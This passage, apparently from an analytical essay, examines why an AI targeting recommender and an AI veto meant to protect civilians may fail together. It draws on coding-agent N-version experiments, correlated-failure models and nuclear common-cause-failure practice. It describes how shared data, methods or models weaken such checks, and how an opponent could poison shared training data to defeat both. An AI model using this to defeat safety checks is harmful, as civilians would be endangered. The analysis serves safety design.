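For decades, cost limited such experiments because each additional program needed another team. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Launch Interceptor experiment with agents in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the exact 1986 specification, 15 worked examples, 200 acceptance tests and one million random inputs. As in 1986, any discrepancy in the 241 results counted as a failure.

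The researchers combined five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 AI models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), which gave 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and only four gave a wrong answer. Python had 18 passes in 23 attempts, Rust had 17 and Pascal had 13. All six Cursor attempts passed, compared with 13 of 15 for Claude Code and eight of 15 for Gemini.

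The admitted programs failed less often on average than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, and the average was 387.44 failures per program in the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115.36 would be expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 29.20, down from 100.51 in 1986 but still large enough to rule out independence.

Using different programming languages did not protect against the main shared fault. Two or more Python programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the count was the same for Rust and for Pascal. If the programs had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Using different agents helped little. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65 percent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared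 with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55 percent). Codex was an exception, since none of its 11 admitted programs, written with several GPT-5 models, ever failed.

The main fault was a geometry error, mostly affecting two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a nearly flat triangle, the two circles differ greatly in size. For example, a circle of radius 5 can contain the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with the fault reports that they do not.

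Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors go back to weaknesses in the specification, but their detailed results only partly support this. They traced just two conditions to a real ambiguity, about how to measure an angle before a comparison with limited precision. For the circle problem, which is difficult, they describe a wrong shortcut by the agents and mention no unclear wording. A clearer specification might have prevented this error, for example with a reminder about flat triangles, but whoever adds the reminder must already know where the mistake will occur. The models also share much of their training data, which could lead them to the same shortcut.

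Three-way voting reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a triple. Of the 17,296 possible triples, 11,844 had no failure in the million tests. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Most of the gain came from two simple sources. The first was a single program that failed 10,469 times, which almost any two others outvote. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been 173. The second was the programs that never failed on their own. At least two of them were in 10,296 of the 11,844 successful triples, so the vote in those triples could not go wrong whatever the third program did.

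The remaining 7,000 triples, with two or three faulty members, are a better test of whether different faults cancel out. In 1,548 of them, voting masked every failure. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. These numbers closely fit a single fault shared by 18 programs. A triple with two of those 18 failed about as often as one of them alone, and voting removed none of their shared errors. In the 1986 experiment, according to Bishop, no fault had occurred in more than four of the 27 programs.

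### From voting programs to a veto

For a recommender and a veto, how often two programs fail together matters more than the result of a three-way vote. Neither Launch Interceptor paper gives the average rate of joint failure across all pairs, but the published counts are enough to calculate it. For the agents, the calculation assumes that 18 programs shared the circle fault. The table gives failures per million inputs.

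| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average single program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Majority vote of three, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Both programs in a pair | 13 | about 57 |
| Both programs in a pair, if independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Redundancy clearly helped in both experiments. A second student program repeated about 2 percent of the first one's failures, and a second agent program repeated about 15 percent. A veto that missed 15 percent of a targeting system's wrong nominations would still stop most of them. But if the programs had failed independently, these shares would have been well under a tenth of one percent. A designer who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore have underestimated joint failures by a factor of over 30 for the students' programs and several hundred for the agents' programs.

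The agents were better programmers than the students, but pairs of their programs failed together about four times as often as pairs of the students' programs. An AI veto similar to the targeting system could therefore protect civilians less well than a less accurate one that makes different mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and generated one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so the exact ratio could easily change with another task or newer models.

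A check can also differ in kind from the program it checks. Walker and Caglayan compared voting with an arrangement in which a separate acceptance check examines one program's answer and calls on another program if it rejects that answer. This check resembles a veto because it judges another system's answer. In their calculation with the NASA failure data, three programs used with such a check fail less often than a three-way vote if the check misses fewer than about 20 percent of the wrong answers. If it misses half, voting is at least as good. The calculation assumes that the check fails independently of the programs, and Walker and Caglayan note that a model without this assumption would be very useful.

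Both Launch Interceptor experiments leave out an important source of shared error, which is faulty input data. Every program received the same radar points, and the reference program computed the correct answers from those points too. If a faulty radar had produced the points, a perfect program would have matched the reference on all 241 results and could still have ordered a launch at the wrong object. Similarly, a recommender and a veto that read the same outdated database entry can make the same mistake even if neither contains a programming fault.

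## Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard one can make many separately written programs fail together, as nearly flat triangles did in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. A 1985 mathematical model shows how much joint failure these differences in difficulty cause on their own, and a 1989 extension shows when two different methods can avoid it.

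### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might have written for the task. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with a task with only four possible programs, whose probabilities of being drawn are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If the first three fail on some input and the fourth does not, its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

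In targeting, x is a civilian site together with the images and records that describe it, and a system fails on x if it takes the site for a military one. Suppose that two contractors use the same general method and have no contact with each other. One builds the recommender and the other builds the veto. On any given site, a failure by one system then makes a failure by the other neither more nor less likely, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all sites, weighted by how often each comes up, gives

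P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single system, and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between sites. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates gives only the first term, E[θ]². Since a variance cannot be negative, this product never overestimates joint failure in the model, and it is exact only if practically every site is equally difficult.

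Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that don't influence each other but are always tossed under the same condition, which varies. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under the other 60 percent. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26 percent of tosses, instead of the 25 percent that independence would give.

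Larger differences in difficulty have a much larger effect. Suppose that 99 percent of civilian sites are easy, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 1 percent are hard, with a difficulty of 0.5. A single system then fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599 of all sites, or about 600 in 100,000. If the errors were independent, both systems would fail on 0.00599² ≈ 0.000036 of the sites, or fewer than four in 100,000. Under the model, both fail on 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025 of the sites, or about 250 in 100,000. This is about 70 times as many, and nearly all of them are hard sites.

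In the same example, only 1 percent of sites are hard, but they account for 83 percent of the recommender's errors (0.005 out of 0.00599). The veto fails on half of these, so its conditional miss rate, the share of wrong nominations it misses, is about 42 percent, even though it misses only 0.6 percent of civilian sites in general. A second veto of the same kind would still let through half of what the first one missed.

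Two systems can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if no input is very hard. In one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable for software, no input causes more than one program in ten to fail, and the average program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Their figures imply that two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. Conversely, systems with independent errors can still often fail together. If every site had a difficulty of 0.5, the errors would be independent and both systems would fail on a quarter of all sites.

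### Two methods with different hard cases

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two teams to use different methods. A team that uses method A draws its program from one pool and a team that uses method B draws from another, so each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

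The covariance is positive if the same sites tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if sites that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the methods are identical, the covariance becomes the variance, and the extended model reduces to the Eckhardt–Lee formula. The extended model fits a recommender and a veto better because the two can use different methods.

Suppose that 1 percent of sites are still hard for each method, but no site is hard for both. Both systems then fail on 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000011 of the sites, or about one in 100,000. This is less than a third of the 0.000036 expected if their failures were independent, although each system alone errs as often as before.

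Even a small overlap between the hard sets removes this advantage:

| Hard sites of the two systems | Both fail, per 100,000 sites | Share of the first system's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---:|---:|
| All shared | 250 | 42% |
| One in ten shared | 26 | 4% |
| None shared | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| For comparison: independent errors | 3.6 | 0.6% |

If a targeting system and its veto share one in ten of their hard sites, they fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but only about a tenth as often as they would if they shared all their hard sites. Using different methods for the two systems can therefore greatly reduce joint failures, even if their failures remain correlated.

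In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. It does occur in experiments, however. Bishop describes one with reactor shutdown programs in which a faulty function in one program always erred by giving a 1 and its counterpart in the other always erred by giving a 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. A veto could imitate this by leaning towards "civilian" where the recommender leans towards "military", but it would then produce more false blocks.

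In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it, and gives a reason to expect positive covariance. If a single underlying difficulty makes both systems more likely to err, the covariance cannot be negative, however differently the systems work. Haze over a city, for example, could cause errors both in a system that recognises buildings by their outlines and in one that looks for playgrounds.

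Using a different method for one of the two systems also doesn't help if that method is much worse. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the two same-method pairs, but it can be higher than that of a pair built entirely with the better method. Littlewood and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a method only because it is different.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested both models on thousands of programs. They collected human solutions to three number problems, submitted to a programming website before AI coding tools became common, and had 14 AI models write solutions to the same problems. They then ran all the programs on the same inputs. Pairs of human programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and so did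 pairs of AI programs.

Pairs of one human-written program and one AI-written program usually did better. For one problem, the researchers selected programs with an average failure rate of one in 10,000. Two human-written programs failed together 168 times less often than a single program failed, and a mixed pair 6,342 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been 10,000. In some other groups of programs for this problem, mixed pairs failed together even less often than independent programs would have. For another problem, with an average failure rate of one in 100,000, mixed pairs failed together only 407 times less often than a single program, compared with 100,000 times for independent failures. Most programs in such reliable groups never fail, so a few faulty ones can change these factors a great deal. The results support the 1989 model's prediction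 that using different sources can help, but the benefit varied too much between tasks to assume the same benefit for a new one.

### What makes a site hard for both systems

Researchers can estimate how difficult an image is by counting how many AI models get it wrong. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) reports such a count for 11 deliberately different models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For 46 percent of the images, all but one of the models were right, and for another 11.5 percent, all but one were wrong. If each model had erred independently on 40 percent of the images, ten or more would have failed on fewer than one image in 1,000. Some of the photographs that nearly every model got wrong may be mislabelled, but images clearly vary widely in how hard they are to recognise.

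Among civilian sites, converted buildings are likely to be hard to classify. A school in a former barracks may still have the perimeter wall, long dormitory blocks and parade ground, and a parade ground and a sports field could look alike from above. Two image systems from different companies could both classify the school as a military compound. Buildings with several uses are also hard to classify. If a clinic occupies the ground floor and a militia office the floor above, no single function code describes the building, and even careful people may disagree about the right answer.

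Systems have few examples of rare building types to learn from. A tented field hospital, for instance, may look more like an army camp than like the hospitals in a training set. Almeida and colleagues found a similar pattern with programming languages. For one problem, 66 percent of the AI models' attempts in Pascal, an older language, did not run or failed every test, compared with about 15 percent in C, C++ and Java. Large commercial models and smaller open ones both did much worse in Pascal, and the researchers suspect that the models' training data contained little Pascal.

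Poor images also make the task harder for every system, though by different amounts. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested 12 image-recognition networks on ordinary photographs and on copies with lines across them. The lines reduced the accuracy of all 12, by between 19 and 54 percentage points. Even if two such networks erred independently on clear images and independently on obstructed ones, their errors would be correlated over a mixture of the two, because both would err more often on the obstructed images.

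Sites that are hard to classify from one kind of evidence can be easy to classify from another. A barracks converted into a school may fool any system that works from overhead images, but a system that reads current school enrolment lists would easily identify it as a school. Designers who want a veto that fails on different sites from the targeting system could therefore try giving it a different kind of evidence.

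### Where the assumptions break down

Both models give averages over all the pairs of systems that teams might have built, but a military has one particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs even if such programs often fail together on average. The reverse can also happen. A military usually can't estimate the difficulty function either, because that would take many separately built systems for the same task. The models therefore can't give the joint failure rate of a particular recommender and veto.

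The draws must also be separate, which they are not when two AI systems share training data, a base model or a vendor. Ghanem argues that such sharing adds correlation beyond what common difficulty causes. In the worked example, suppose that half of the available base models fail on each hard site, and that every system inherits the failures of its base model. Two systems with different, separately chosen base models then fail together on a quarter of the hard sites. If they share a base model, they fail together on half of the hard sites, and the veto misses 83 percent of the wrong nominations instead of 42 percent.

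The two models also describe systems at a single moment, while developers keep testing and correcting them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions' failures less diverse. Suppose developers test both the recommender and the veto on typical sites, and this reduces each system's failure rate on easy sites from 0.001 to 0.0001 but does not change it on hard ones. Each system now fails on about 510 sites in 100,000 instead of 600. They still fail together on 250, because almost all the corrected errors were ones the other system would have caught. The conditional miss rate therefore rises from 42 to 49 percent.

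Eckhardt and Lee also assumed that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. A war can change the distribution within days, for example when fighting moves from open country into a city. If the share of hard sites rises from 1 to 3 percent, joint failures triple to 750 per 100,000 sites. The ratio of joint failures to the number expected if the systems failed independently falls from 70 to 29, because each system's own error rate also rises. An analyst who watched only this ratio would think the pair had improved. Sites may also arrive in clusters, such as all the buildings of one former base, which leaves the long-run average the same but can concentrate many joint failures in a single target list.

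Difficulty can depend strongly on the choice of inputs, as it did in the problem for which Almeida and colleagues found the best mixed pairs. The task was to do a calculation on all the whole numbers between two given ones. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, the human programs failed about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 2.5 percent for programs by commercial AI models. The test inputs combined every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many of the programmers therefore probably forgot that a user might enter the larger number first. If the testers had always put the smaller number first, the same programs would have shown almost none of this difficulty.

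A fixed distribution also doesn't account for an opponent who chooses the inputs. An armed group can create hard sites by parking launchers beside clinics, and it may want its enemy to bomb a clinic if the outrage would help its cause. The worst available site then matters more than the average. In the worked example, if the two systems have the same hard sites, an opponent who picks one of them makes both fail 25 percent of the time. If they have no hard sites in common, the opponent can make both fail at most 0.05 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.001). Using different methods therefore protects against a deliberate opponent as well as against chance, unless the opponent finds a trick that works on both systems. Ghanem warns that anything two systems share is also a shared target for attack. For example, an opponent could tamper with a common source of training data to make the same sites hard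 for both.

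## What nuclear safety knows about failures with a common cause

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, and the plant needs pumps, valves and electricity to remove it. Designers install two or more sets of this equipment, but a single event that disables all of them can still lead to a meltdown. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more components from a single cause. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), a policy paper from the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), dates the concern about such failures in reactor protection systems to the mid-1960s.

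Nuclear engineers start from the particular equipment in one plant and ask what two components have in common and how one fault could affect both. A military with one recommender and one veto can ask the same questions about that pair, whereas the difficulty models give only averages.

### How one cause reaches two components

Engineers distinguish the root cause of a failure, the basic reason a component fails, from the *coupling factor*, what two components share that lets one cause affect both. A defence removes the root cause or breaks the coupling.

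Suppose a maintenance manual gives the wrong setting for a valve. If a technician uses it to adjust both the main valve and its backup on the same afternoon, both will be set wrong. Correcting the manual removes the root cause, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. If the plant instead adjusts the backup a week later, after testing the main valve, it can break the coupling even though nobody suspected the manual. Defences against coupling are valuable mainly because they can work against causes nobody has thought of.

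The standard example of a common-cause failure is the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. Workers had opened a seal where cables passed through the wall between a cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), they needed to add cables, and the plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the cable room's side. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) recounts that a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle set fire to the temporary polyurethane seal. The fire then spread through the wall.

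The fire did most of its damage in an area of the reactor building only about 40 by 20 feet, where many cables ran close together. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) puts the number of cables damaged or assumed damaged at 1,611. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International counts 628 safety-related cables among them, serving both of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment. As the insulation burned off, the wires shorted, and valves, pumps and blowers lost their control power. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of Unit 1 and most of those of Unit 2. Operators still shut both reactors down safely and kept them cool with ordinary pumps outside the emergency systems.

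The fire hardly touched the safety equipment. Counting the pumps would have shown two separate sets, and only a plan of the cable routes would have shown the coupling factor. The NRC afterwards required barriers or distance between redundant circuits, so that a fire in one set could not reach the other. It had issued guidance on physical separation in 1974, but that was after Browns Ferry received its construction permit in 1966. Collins, Levine and colleagues remarked in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976) that many things seemed evident only after the fire. Target lists and no-strike lists can look just as separate, although US staff may draft the no-strike list by searching the target database.

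The four sets of emergency power equipment at the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden were coupled electrically. Each had a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply. On 25 July 2006, work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit, and the voltage inside the plant dropped and then rose to about 20 percent above normal. The surge disabled the battery-backed supplies in two of the sets. The diesel generators in those sets started but did not connect to the plant, because their controls needed electricity from the failed supplies. The other two sets worked and were enough to cool the reactor. About 22 minutes later, operators connected the two disconnected generators by hand.

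All four battery-backed supplies had the same design, and the same surge reached all of them, so the plant was partly lucky to lose only two. Forsmark also had an easily overlooked dependence, because the generators meant to replace lost electricity needed some electricity to do so. A veto can similarly depend on the recommender. If it searches for schools around the recommender's coordinates and those are wrong, it will search the wrong place.

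### The beta factor and its successors

The simplest model of common-cause failure has one extra parameter. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. Suppose that each of two identical pumps fails on one demand in a hundred (Q = 0.01) and that β is 0.1. A shared cause then disables both pumps with probability βQ = 0.001, and each pump fails from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)Q = 0.009. Both pumps fail if the shared cause occurs or if two separate causes coincide:

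P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If the pumps failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0001. Only a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause shared with the other pump, but that tenth makes joint failure 11 times as likely and accounts for more than 90 percent of joint failures.

Shared causes also limit what an engineer can gain from better or additional pumps:

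| Equipment, with β = 0.1 | All fail, if independent | All fail, beta-factor model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two pumps, each failing once in 100 demands | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Three pumps, each failing once in 100 demands | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| Two pumps, each failing once in 1,000 demands | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Making each pump ten times as reliable makes joint failure only ten times rarer, instead of a hundred. The third pump adds almost no protection, but this is partly an artefact of the model's assumption that a shared cause disables every pump in the group.

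The multiple Greek letter model drops that assumption by adding a parameter for each further unit. With three pumps, γ is the probability that a cause which disables a given pump and at least one other disables all three. If γ is 0.3, a single cause disables all three with probability βγQ = 0.0003, so the third pump does reduce the risk of losing every pump. A fourth pump adds another parameter, δ.

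The alpha-factor model describes the same thing in a form closer to the records that plants keep. Each α is the share of failure events that involve a given number of units. Suppose plants with pairs of pumps report 100 failure events, and both pumps failed in five of them. Then α₁ is 0.95 and α₂ is 0.05. The events include 105 individual pump failures, ten of which were joint, so β is 10/105, or about 0.095. Counting events instead of pumps avoids treating one joint failure as two separate observations, which would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

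A single plant has too few joint failures to estimate any of these parameters, so analysts pool events from many plants. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) explains how, and the agency refined the method in its 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485. Analysts judge whether each pooled event could have happened at the plant they are studying. For example, if contaminated fuel stopped two diesel generators that shared a tank, the event counts for less at a plant with separate tanks. Analysts also give partial weight to doubtful cases, such as a second pump that still ran but was close to failing, and adjust for plants with different numbers of units.

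This procedure involves a good deal of judgment, and the averages can overstate or understate the risk. NRC staff and Idaho National Laboratory have discussed cases in which uncertainty about how to group components could lead to an overestimate. A pooled average also mixes causes that a particular plant has eliminated with others to which it is still exposed. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer approach that explicitly accounts for the causes of past failures.

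The average no longer applies once inspectors know why one component failed. If they trace the failure to poor maintenance, the NRC adjusts the probability that the same deficiency affected the redundant components, and this adjustment often accounts for much of the estimated risk. A command that traces a wrong nomination to an old database entry could similarly check whether the veto reads the same entry and which other entries are as old.

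### A shared-cause formula for two unlike systems

The beta factor suits identical units with the same failure rate. A recommender and a veto do different jobs and may have very different error rates. In the earlier example with 80 missed blocks, the recommender wrongly nominates 200 of 100,000 civilian sites, while the veto would miss 5,000. If a shared cause accounts for 74 errors of each system, that is 37 percent of the recommender's errors but only about 1.5 percent of the veto's, so a single β cannot describe both.

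For civilians, the share of the recommender's errors matters more, because the veto judges only what the recommender proposes. The *shared-cause fraction*, s, is the share of the recommender's wrong nominations whose cause also defeats the veto. The veto misses all of these. If it misses the others at its ordinary miss rate, v, then

conditional miss rate = s + (1 − s)v

If testers know the conditional miss rate and v, they can solve for s:

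s = (conditional miss rate − v) / (1 − v)

With an ordinary miss rate of 0.05 and a conditional miss rate of 0.40, s is 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37. Of the 200 wrong nominations, about 74 have a cause that also defeats the veto. The veto misses 5 percent of the other 126, or about six, which brings the total missed to 80.

The formula shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change to the veto | v | s | Missed blocks, out of 200 |
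|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.05 | 0.37 | 80 |
| Halve the ordinary miss rate | 0.025 | 0.37 | 77 |
| Eliminate ordinary misses | 0 | 0.37 | 74 |
| Halve the shared-cause fraction | 0.05 | 0.18 | 45 |

Perfecting the veto on ordinary schools and clinics would prevent six of the 80 missed blocks. Halving the shared-cause fraction would prevent 35, even if the veto's score on ordinary sites did not improve.

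Investigators can break s down by cause. Suppose they trace 40 of the 74 shared errors to database entries that both systems read, 20 to the same obscured satellite images and 14 to a mistake that both image models make. If the veto then switches to separate, up-to-date records that identify the 40 sites correctly, s falls from 0.37 to 0.17 and the number of missed blocks falls to about 42, even though the recommender is as inaccurate as before. s depends on the veto as well as the recommender, because a database error counts towards s only if it can also mislead the veto.

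The formula treats a shared cause as all or nothing, but a hard site may only raise the chance that the veto errs. In the earlier example of hard and easy sites, two separately built systems shared no faulty component, yet the second repeated 42 percent of the first one's errors. The formula gives an s of about 0.41 for those figures, although no investigator could trace 41 of every 100 errors to a definite common cause. An s calculated from test results therefore measures excess joint failure, some of which may come from the difficulty of the sites alone. The formula also cannot describe a veto that does better on the recommender's mistakes than on other sites, because s would have to be negative.

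### Six kinds of diversity

Computers made common-cause failure a greater worry for nuclear regulators. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread out in time. If two pumps have the same bearing defect, they will probably wear out weeks apart, so the plant can find and repair the first before the second fails. But a programming error shared by two computers can make both fail at the same instant. Ariane 5's guidance units failed this way, almost simultaneously. Yet most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software, according to Zhang, Bao and colleagues in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*.

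In 1994 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory completed a method for the NRC, which engineers usually call NUREG/CR-6303. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

| Kind | What differs | Example in a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, build or test the systems | Two companies with separate staff |
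| Design | The technical approach | Analogue circuits beside a digital computer |
| Software | The programs | Different algorithms for the same calculation |
| Functional | The physical action | Inserting control rods or injecting boron, which also stops the reaction |
| Signal | The quantity measured | Coolant pressure or the number of neutrons |
| Equipment | The hardware | Processors from different manufacturers |

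In the Launch Interceptor experiments, different programmers wrote separate programs, but all the programs performed the same function using the same signal. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well two systems would do if they measured different things.

In Preckshot's method, analysts divide the plant's instrumentation into blocks, drawn so that a fault inside one block will not spread to others. They then assume that one design error disables all the blocks that are identical or too similar, so the method does not need a probability for that error. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, they check whether the remaining equipment could still protect the public. This equipment may belong to any of four layers: the normal control system, the system that shuts the reactor down, the system that starts emergency cooling, and the displays and controls that operators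 use.

The method leaves open how much diversity is enough. Wood, Belles and colleagues tried to answer this for the NRC in *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010). Their strongest strategy pairs different technologies, such as analogue and digital. A weaker one uses different approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary processor and a chip with fixed logic, and the weakest uses two variants of the same approach, such as processors with different architectures. A worksheet gives points for each difference and compares the total with the diversity in existing systems, including some outside the nuclear industry. A high score means that a design resembles established practice, but it doesn't measure how often the two systems would fail together. A designer could collect many points for different suppliers and processors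 while both systems still read the same faulty sensor.

### What the US regulator now accepts

In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy for digital protection systems that required applicants to analyse each possible common-cause failure for each accident in the safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, applicants had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that also gave protection.

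By 2022 the staff wanted more flexibility. Dorman proposed to keep the requirement to assess a plant's vulnerability to digital common-cause failures, in proportion to the risk. But applicants could use risk calculations in the assessment and rely on measures other than diversity if they could justify them. They would still need a diverse backup if a failure was significant for the plant's risk and nothing else dealt with it adequately. The commissioners approved an expanded policy in May 2023 in the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). A year later, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) set out instructions for the agency's reviewers.

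Even with the new flexibility, the staff would not accept a calculation in which better design techniques made a digital common-cause failure improbable in the most important systems. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to estimate confidently how likely such a failure is. Applicants may instead use a bounding assessment, in which they assume a pessimistic probability for the failure and calculate how much the risk of an accident would rise. If the rise is small even then, they may not need a diverse backup. The limit on probability estimates also matters for anyone who hopes to calculate the shared-cause fraction of an AI veto.

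The backup may be automatic or manual, and may perform a different function. It need not meet the full standard for safety equipment, provided that it is reliable enough for the job and unlikely to fail from the same cause. The ordinary pumps at Browns Ferry were useful for the same reason. For targeting, this suggests that a simple check with its own source of information could be more useful than a sophisticated one that relies on the same source as the recommender.

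The one requirement the staff would not relax was that the main control room have displays and manual controls independent of the digital system and different from it. These let operators monitor the most important safety functions and take over. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to apply risk calculations here too. Dorman answered that without this equipment operators could not take manual control if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system, although a plant could still request an exemption. An officer who reviews a strike entirely on the recommender's screen lacks a comparable protection, because the evidence on the screen may contain the error the officer is supposed to catch.

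### Where targeting differs from a reactor

Nuclear analysts have decades of failure records, and pumps at different plants are similar enough that analysts can pool the results. A pump test gives a clear result the same day. A wrong nomination may come to light only if somebody investigates the strike, and otherwise it goes uncounted. Militaries keep many of these records secret, and developers change the software often enough that last year's errors may not resemble this year's. If the NRC does not trust estimates for software with a narrow, exactly specified task, a precise shared-cause fraction for two AI systems deserves even less trust, unless testers have measured it on many of the recommender's actual errors.

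A reactor also has a known safe state. Shutting it down unnecessarily costs the owner money but endangers few people as long as cooling continues, so designers can let a protection system act on slight evidence. But holding fire can lead to deaths, for example if a missile launcher is about to fire at a city. The analogy fits deliberate targeting better than dynamic targeting, because a strike on a fixed building can often wait a day for a new photograph, while a dynamic target may be gone within minutes.

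The beta factor describes accidental failures in equipment such as pumps, and nuclear plants guard against saboteurs under separate security rules. In war, an opponent can study the recommender and the veto and, as Ghanem warned, attack whatever they share. Nearly every wrong nomination at the sites the opponent chooses could then get past the veto, even if peacetime tests gave a low shared-cause fraction.

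The bounding approach still works best despite these differences, because it does not depend on good statistics. Suppose that investigators examine 200 wrong nominations and can show that half came from faults that could not have affected the veto, such as a slip in the recommender's own code. If they count the other 100, whose causes they cannot settle, as shared, s is 0.5, and the veto misses all of those plus about five of the rest. A commander could then plan for the veto to miss about 105 of the 200, instead of the ten that multiplying the error rates would suggest. The figure still depends on future errors resembling past ones and on the veto missing unshared errors at its ordinary rate.

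Engineers can apply Preckshot's procedure without knowing any error rates. They list everything the recommender and the veto share, assume each item is wrong in turn, and trace what could still stop the strike. Suppose both systems read the target database, and the veto's only other source is a no-strike list drafted from that database. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the error will probably pass through both systems, and only a person with other information could catch it.

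## What a veto can catch when it reads the same evidence

A recommender can mistake a school for a barracks by misreading good evidence, for example by overlooking a playground that is clearly visible in a photograph. It can also make this mistake because the evidence is wrong or ambiguous. The photograph may have been taken before the school opened, or it may show only a wall, a yard and a long building, which could belong to either. A veto that reads the same photograph may detect the playground and correct the misreading, but it cannot determine from an old photograph what the building has since become.

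Misleading evidence that both systems read therefore adds to the shared-cause fraction, and better software cannot remove that contribution. If such evidence causes 80 of a recommender's 200 wrong nominations, even a veto that never misreads anything will miss those 80, a conditional miss rate of 40 percent.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove a similar limit for juries. In the classical theory, which goes back to Condorcet, each juror is right more than half the time, independently of the others, and a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the correct majority verdict. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 jurors is right about 98 percent of the time. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, and in Dietrich and List's model the truth affects their votes only through that evidence.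 As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten, a very large jury will be wrong in about one trial in ten.

### Misreadings in early targeting software

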